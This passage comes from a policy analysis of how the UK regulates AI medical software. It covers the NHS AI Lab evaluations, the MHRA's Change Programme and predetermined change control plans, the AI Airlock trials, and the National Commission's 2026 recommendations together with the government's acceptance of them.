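The partners do not appear to have published figures for visitors or enquiries, but NICE paid for an evaluation. Under NICE's *Consultancy Agreement for Specific Project Services* (2021), the research institute RAND Europe was the project's independent evaluation partner from June 2021 to March 2023. The specification on Contracts Finder, the government's website for public contracts, lists the work's value as £138,000. As its title indicates, RAND's *Process evaluation of the Multi-Agency Advisory Service (MAAS)* examined how the partners set up and ran the service. In the AI and Digital Regulations Service's *Navigating the Future*, the partners wrote that their evaluator had helped them keep to the service's goals. The contract ended before the full website opened, so the evaluation could not show whether companies were reaching patients sooner.

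The largest study is the University of Edinburgh's evaluation of the whole Lab, which NHS England commissioned in March 2024. By December 2024, according to Arden & GEM, the team had reviewed 1,021 documents, held 85 interviews and observed 12 meetings and workshops. Digital Health News' *Evaluation of NHS AI Lab calls for national support for AI initiatives* (2025) quoted the evaluation's finding that the Lab had made "considerable progress" in supporting new products and learning how to use them, although digital change in health and care had been "slow and uneven". The evaluators recommended a coordinated national approach that included developing regulation.

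They estimated savings for some of the more mature products that the Lab had funded. One tool that helps clinicians make urgent treatment decisions had cost £1.25 million and saved an estimated £44 million across 150,000 patients. They could say much less about what the Lab's work on regulation had achieved, because they found that the benefits of regulatory reform were harder to measure and would take longer to appear.

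Cresswell and Williams (2026), two members of the Edinburgh team, later compared the Lab with two earlier NHS programmes in *Large-scale system-level digitalisation initiatives in the National Health Service in England*. All three lacked good baseline data, which helps to explain the difficulty. A manager told them that the Lab's original business case had "promised a lot" but had not led anyone to set baseline measures. If nobody recorded how long companies took to get through the rules before 2023, it is now impossible to work out how much time the website has saved them. The evaluation was also largely retrospective, and only three of the 85 people interviewed were regulators, compared with 22 from NHS England and 14 from suppliers. It is therefore weak evidence about whether the four regulators worked better together, though it is good evidence about the Lab as a funder of products.

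The Usher Institute's *Independent evaluation highlights impact and future potential of NHS AI Lab*, the university's own summary, lists the barriers as procurement, fitting new tools into existing systems, and products that did not match what the NHS needed. This suggests that regulation was not the main obstacle for products that had reached the NHS. Our Sheffield company could do everything on the website correctly and still not find a hospital with a clear way to buy its program.

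NHS England and CERSI-AI, a research centre for the regulation of AI, held workshops in London with developers and clinical adopters who had used the service. They worked with BJSS, which had built the website and so had an interest in the result. The write-up was frank all the same, though the AI and Digital Regulations Service published it with a warning that it did not represent the partners' views. Participants wanted an obvious place to start, defined milestones, templates, realistic time estimates for each stage and clearer directions to people who could help, rather than more guidance.

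A better website could meet most of those requests. Participants also asked what evidence counts as sufficient, but the website could include that only where NICE and the approved bodies have already decided it.

### Informal coordination and separate powers

A chapter on the UK in the *Research Handbook on Health, AI and the Law* (Solaiman and Cohen, eds., 2024) criticises regulators for coordinating informally while the formal divisions between them persist, and for relying heavily on guidance that has no legal force. It calls the HRA's efforts, including its part in the joint service, "largely structural rather than substantive", because they clarify where each regulatory route begins and ends without changing what it requires.

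The chapter's best evidence comes from the CQC, which ran two rounds of its own sandbox, one on software that decides how urgently patients need care and one on machine learning in diagnosis. The CQC concluded that AI was blurring the line between a device and a health service, and that regulation of at least some technology suppliers was inevitable. But it lacked the technical expertise for that work, and its powers cover only organisations that provide certain listed services. It had also not been collecting the information needed to assess services that used machine learning. Other regulators could share their expertise with the CQC but could not give it powers over a software company.

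The best reply is that the divisions exist for a reason. Staff in a single merged regulator would still have to answer two different questions, whether a program is safe to sell and whether it is worth its price. A merger would also probably take years, while the joint service took about two and a half years and cost little. Under NICE's specification, the project was meant to identify and resolve barriers in the regulatory pathway besides publishing guidance, so staff who met every week to write a website might also find out where their rules clashed.

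Regulators can coordinate their reviews as well as their advice without merging. For trials of medicines, the HRA, the MHRA and an ethics committee already work in parallel from a single application, which shortens the review. When the *Research Handbook* appeared in 2024, they were still exploring something similar for medical devices. A single application for research ethics review and clinical investigation would help the Sheffield company more than clear advice on why it needs two.

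That reply is persuasive where rules exist but are hard to navigate. For an algorithm that keeps changing after approval, the joint service's page on updating devices can only explain existing law.

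## The case for changing the law itself

If the law requires a new assessment for every significant change, a sepsis alarm that relearns every night is impractical. Better advice would only help the company that makes it find this out sooner.

Fixed algorithms have a milder form of the same problem. A program for spotting wrist fractures may become less accurate as the hospital buys new scanners and its patients grow older, even if nobody alters the program. An assessor who tested it two years ago could not have measured that decline.

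The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, an expert body the MHRA set up in September 2025, made this argument central to its report a year later. According to HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*, the Commission concluded that current approaches largely suit products that are "more static" and can be judged reliably at a single moment. AI products may change quickly and perform differently between hospitals. The MHRA had started work on the problem five years earlier.

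### The MHRA's Change Programme

The reform dates from 16 September 2021, when the MHRA published its *Software and AI as a Medical Device Change Programme*. The *Software and AI as a Medical Device Change Programme roadmap*, published in 2022, gives the details in eleven numbered work packages, eight on medical software in general and three on AI. Three of the eight have no tasks of their own because the agency moved their content into the others.

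Only five of the 33 tasks in the remaining packages involve secondary legislation, meaning rules ministers make under an existing Act. The regulator evidently thought it could fix most of the problems by explaining existing law better, which supports Joshi's position. But the five legal tasks cover how strictly the law treats software, what every product must prove, how a product may change, cyber security, and a supervised early route to market. Guidance can only interpret the current rules on these matters, not replace them.

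The first package deals with qualification, or whether software is a medical device. The MHRA planned guidance on the boundary between medical and wellbeing products, on writing an intended purpose, and on who counts as the manufacturer when someone modifies open-source code. Ministers also planned to define software in law as "a set of instructions that processes input data and creates output data", according to the MHRA's *Chapter 10 software as a medical device*. That wording is broad enough to cover nearly any program, so most cases would still depend on intended purpose.

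The MHRA accepted that the 2002 Regulations do not match software's class to its risk. It promised rules closer to those of an international forum of device regulators. The forum ranks software by how serious the patient's condition is and how much a decision depends on the software's output. A program that helps decide whether someone is having a stroke would rank above one that tracks a mild rash.

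On evidence, the agency planned to revise the basic safety and performance requirements and to write joint guidance with the HRA on research. It also wanted to settle whether a company that runs its program on last year's X-rays, without affecting any patient, must notify the MHRA of a clinical investigation. Work on bias included an experiment that would add synthetic records for under-represented groups to a dataset and compare the results with those of existing methods for correcting imbalance.

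Project Glass Box, the package on explainability, starts from the idea that a clinician and a program work as a team. A program may be accurate on its own and still cause harm if doctors misread its score. The MHRA planned guidance on testing the two together.

The work package on adaptive algorithms is named after the Ship of Theseus, the puzzle about whether a ship remains the same once every plank has been replaced. The MHRA distinguished four kinds of product: those that never change, those that makers retrain in batches, those adjusted to individual patients, and those that learn continuously from incoming data. It thought existing procedures already covered batch retraining, although they needed to be clearer and quicker. It used the phrase "novel challenges" only for continuous learning. The claim that device law cannot cope with changing software is therefore too broad.

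The MHRA had very few people to do all this work. In April 2024, it said about three full-time staff were working on AI as a medical device, and it expected to have about 7.5 within a year. The Regulatory Horizons Council, which advises ministers on rules for new technology, had recommended long-term funding for the agency. HTN reported that the government accepted this in principle and pointed to £1 million of launch funding. In the UK government's *The regulation of artificial intelligence as a medical device*, ministers told the Council that their reform agreed with most of its recommendations. Accepting the funding recommendation in principle did not itself pay for more staff, though, and understaffing probably explains some of the delay that followed.

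The NHS AI Lab's clearest contribution was money for the AI Airlock, the MHRA's supervised testing scheme. The MHRA's roadmap also lists the other three bodies behind the joint advice service as partners. Joshi was still Director of AI at NHSX when the Change Programme began, but the roadmap does not name her, and the Airlock opened two years after she left.

### How a predetermined change control plan works

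The roadmap's main legal remedy for products that change is the predetermined change control plan. The maker states in advance what it may change, how it will test each change and how much performance may change. Within those limits, it would not have to report a change to the MHRA or an approved body.

Suppose a sepsis alarm catches 85 of every 100 cases when it goes on sale, and wrongly flags 10 of every 100 patients who do not have sepsis. The maker first writes down what may change. Once a month, the alarm may use the hospital's own records to adjust the weight it gives to temperature, blood pressure and other readings, but it may not start using a new kind of data.

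The maker then explains how it will test each update. Before an update goes live, staff will run it on 5,000 patient records that were not used to train the alarm, and compare the results by sex and ethnic group. The plan also requires every version to catch at least 85 of every 100 sepsis cases and give no more than 12 false alarms per 100 patients without sepsis. An outside assessor would review the plan before the first version goes on sale.

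In March, the updated alarm catches 88 sepsis cases with nine false alarms. The company installs it and records the change. In April, the next version catches 90 cases but gives 14 false alarms, so the company must keep the March version or seek a new assessment. The plan does not cover offering the alarm for children, because that would change the alarm's intended purpose.

This replaces assessing every version with assessing the method for producing versions. Someone still has to set the limits, and the 5,000 test records will slowly go out of date. Monthly updates leave time for testing, but continuous learning does not. If an alarm changed after every patient, its maker would have to automate the test or hold changes back until the test had run.

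In 2024 the MHRA intended to include these plans in the reformed regulations, at first on a voluntary basis. The Commission later found that the existing framework still did not easily allow manufacturers to update their models, and asked for a clear way to authorise changes in advance. The next step is draft guidance on managing changes to AI devices, which the MHRA has promised by December 2026, more than five years after it announced the programme.

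### What became of the gaps

The table lists faults alongside the measures meant to correct them. It covers the faults that Harwich and Martinez and the NHSX survey found in 2019 and 2020, and some that the MHRA added in its 2022 roadmap.

| Gap | Raised in | Measure | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guide through the process | 2019 | AI and Digital Regulations Service | Running since June 2023 |
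| Developers unsure whether software is a device | 2019 | Guidance on intended purpose; legal definition of software | Guidance published; legal change proposed |
| No regulator directly oversees training data | 2019 | Guidance on bias; international recommendations on datasets | Guidance only |
| No standard for validating an algorithm | 2019 | Ten principles of good machine learning practice | Guidance only |
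| Unclear rules for adaptive algorithms | 2019 | Predetermined change control plans | Principles published; draft guidance due December 2026 |
| Regulators unable to trace devices | 2020 | MHRA registration; version control | Registration in force; version control proposed |
| Few reports of harm from software | 2022 | Stronger post-market surveillance | In force since 16 June 2025 |
| Software in too low a risk class | 2022 | New classification rules | Proposed; consultation due in 2027 |
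| Evidence hard to gather before sale | 2022 | AI Airlock; staged authorisation | Two Airlock phases complete, applications for a third opened in October 2026; staged authorisation proposed |

The surveillance rules are the programme's main legal result so far, and they apply to all medical devices. The MHRA had hoped to have them in place by summer 2024 but was about a year late. They matter for AI because software usually harms people indirectly. If a program gives a patient with chest pain a low risk score and a doctor sends the patient home, the hospital may record a missed heart attack without anyone thinking of the program. The rules' stronger duty to report helps only if someone makes that connection. The MHRA's investigations had found that makers and users often failed to report incidents of this sort.

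Reclassification has moved more slowly. In the roadmap, the MHRA promised new rules, and in 2024 it repeated that many AI products would move to a higher risk class. In September 2026 the Commission was still warning that makers place many of their own AI products in class I, which leaves regulators knowing little about the products' risks and benefits. The MHRA will consult in 2027 on which AI products count as devices and how to classify them, according to Patient Safety Learning's *UK Government backs recommendations of NHS doctors-led AI Commission* (2026).

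Other legislation was also delayed. In August 2025 the MHRA (2025) said it would publish draft rules on new routes to market later that year, but it did not publish its draft amendment to the Regulations until May 2026. Joshi and Morley argued in 2019 that regulators would always be slower than innovators, and these delays support their argument. They are also a reason to legislate for change control plans, which would let makers update their products without waiting for Parliament each time.

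### What the AI Airlock tested

In the roadmap, the airlock was a possible route to market. A maker that struggled to gather evidence before sale could have supplied its product for a limited period, under close monitoring, with set conditions for entry and exit. The scheme that the MHRA opened in 2024 had the more modest aim of finding out where the present rules caused difficulty, with developers, approved bodies, the NHS and other regulators working through real products.

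The pilot ran from April 2024 to March 2025, and the second phase until March 2026. The MHRA received 51 applications for the second phase and chose seven candidates, according to its *AI Airlock Phase 2 Programme Report*. They worked on three regulatory problems, partly through workshops in which experts acted out what might happen to a product.

The MHRA's *AI Airlock Scope of Intended Purpose Simulation Report* describes a workshop on products that expand beyond their stated purpose. Participants examined TORTUS, a tool built on a large language model that listens to consultations. Its maker had placed it in class I. They looked at how new functions, links to other systems and actual use could change a product's scope and class, and whether controls could detect declining performance or use outside the stated purpose.

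Such tools show why it is hard to separate medical devices from other software. Under recent MHRA guidance, a product is not a medical device if it is intended only to transcribe or summarise a consultation, draft letters or suggest clinical codes for a clinician to review. If its maker adds a feature that suggests a diagnosis, device law probably applies. The doctor may see only one more button on the same screen. These tools are also spreading quickly. Robinson (2026), in *MHRA Sets Out 44 AI Recommendations for UK Healthcare*, reported that one supplier's product would soon be in 1,239 GP practices in the Midlands.

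The Airlock can reveal faults in the rules, but seven products are too few to show how common those faults are. Its companies also volunteered, and a maker with something to hide would be unlikely to apply. The MHRA opened applications for a third phase in October 2026, this time on monitoring products after sale.

### The National Commission

Alastair Denniston, an NHS consultant, chaired the Commission, and Henrietta Hughes, a GP and the Patient Safety Commissioner for England, was deputy chair. It advises the MHRA and has no statutory powers. Its call for evidence ran from December 2025 to February 2026 and drew 761 responses. HTN's *National commission into AI regulation highlights shared accountability, post-market surveillance, innovation* (2026) reports that 73% of respondents disagreed or strongly disagreed that the present framework was sufficient to ensure safety and performance.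 About 61% thought the requirements for clinical evidence were inadequate, and 65% wanted more on post-market surveillance, although the stronger surveillance rules had been in force for six months when the call opened.

The respondents chose to take part, and people dissatisfied with the rules had more reason to do so. The 73% is therefore not an estimate of what clinicians, companies or the public think. Disagreement also doesn't show what kind of change someone wants, since a patient who finds the rules too lax and a developer who finds them unworkable might give the same answer. In *AI in healthcare*, the law firm Browne Jacobson interpreted the responses as a call for significant reform short of a complete overhaul.

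The Commission also drew on broader evidence. It heard from more than 12,000 people in all, according to the MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026), and commissioned nationally representative polling. The Health Foundation held workshops with 78 members of the public in Cardiff, Milton Keynes and York. Participants put accuracy first and wanted human oversight. This is better evidence of what the public expects, but few participants probably knew whether the 2002 Regulations already met those expectations.

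On 10 September 2026 the Commission published 44 recommendations. It recommended that the MHRA systematically review the Regulations and update them where necessary for software and AI. Other recommendations would require monitoring throughout a product's working life, let the public search for safety information about a particular device, and make it possible to identify which version a hospital is using. The Commission also wants stronger enforcement, including fines for manufacturers that break the law.

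Its boldest proposal is staged authorisation, which the MHRA compared to a learner driver's L-plates. A new product would start under tight limits in a few hospitals that had shown they could supervise it. The maker would collect evidence there and apply for fuller authorisation if the product proved safe. This closely resembles the airlock in the 2022 roadmap, an idea that had still not become a route to market four years later.

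The government replied on 6 October 2026 and accepted all 44 recommendations. *UK Government Backs Plan for Healthcare AI Regulation* (Robinson, 2026) reported that the government promised to explore staged authorisation and to publish a full timetable by spring 2027. A promise to explore staged authorisation does not commit the government to introducing it, and accepting the recommendations does not amend the Regulations. Until ministers bring in new rules, a company launching a class I product in Great Britain can still self-certify it.

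### Objections from industry and patient safety bodies

ABHI, a trade association for health technology companies, told the MHRA that enforcement was a large part of the problem. Regulators are used to devices that fail visibly, whereas software misleads people or slowly becomes less accurate. Enforcement against self-certified products had been especially hard to see, and ABHI warned that without it companies do not compete on equal terms. If so, rewriting the classes may achieve little while nobody checks whether manufacturers comply with the current ones. But moving a product to class IIa means an approved body must assess it before sale, so patients depend less on the MHRA finding faults later. Reclassification and enforcement work together, and both need staff.

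Companies also worry about rules that apply only in Britain. The MHRA conceded in its roadmap that departing from international consensus can burden the market. Recognising CE marks indefinitely, as planned, would reduce that burden, but a stricter British class would then mainly affect makers without a European certificate. That group is smaller, but it includes companies that certify their own software for Great Britain and have never had an outside assessment.

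Patient safety bodies have broadly welcomed the reform, with reservations about how well anyone understands the products. Rosie Benneyworth, interim chief executive of the Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB), which investigates patient safety in England, said in *Our response to the National Commission's recommendations on safe adoption of AI* (2026) that the safety implications of voice tools in hospitals were not fully understood. HSSIB has opened an investigation into these tools. This uncertainty complicates the case for staged authorisation, which would admit some products before their makers have all the evidence. The Commission proposes to limit such products to a few places and supervise them closely. That is a fair response, since self-certified products already reach patients without outside assessment or close supervision, but it depends on hospitals having the staff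 to supervise.

Jennifer Dixon, chief executive of the Health Foundation, thought the real test would be whether the NHS had the capacity, skills and systems to monitor AI at the scale needed. Haris Shuaib, who had praised the joint advice service in 2023 and now runs Newton's Tree, which monitors AI in hospitals, said a product's performance could change once it was in routine use. His company stands to gain from a monitoring requirement, but his point is plausible, and it is why a single assessment before sale is not enough.

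### What the Commission found on coordination

The Commission wanted better coordination as well as legal reform. One of its three areas of recommendations covers responsibility across the whole health system, which it wants manufacturers, hospitals, professionals and regulators to share in defined ways. Contracts between manufacturers and hospitals should state who controls which risks, so that frontline staff do not carry all the responsibility once a product is in use. The Commission also asked the Department of Health and Social Care to bring organisations together to ensure patients have redress when care falls short.

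This goes further than the coordination Joshi had asked for, which was mainly about helping developers work out how to get their products to market. A hospital that monitors a product needs the maker to report changes, the maker needs data from the hospital, and the MHRA needs both to report problems. Law can impose some of these duties, but the organisations still have to arrange how they share the information.

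Some of the older confusion also remains. Harwich and Martinez found in 2019 that companies did not know whether their projects counted as research. More than three years after the joint service opened, the Health Research Authority said in *HRA welcomes new recommendations on AI regulation in healthcare* (2026) that it had told the Commission people needed greater clarity about this.
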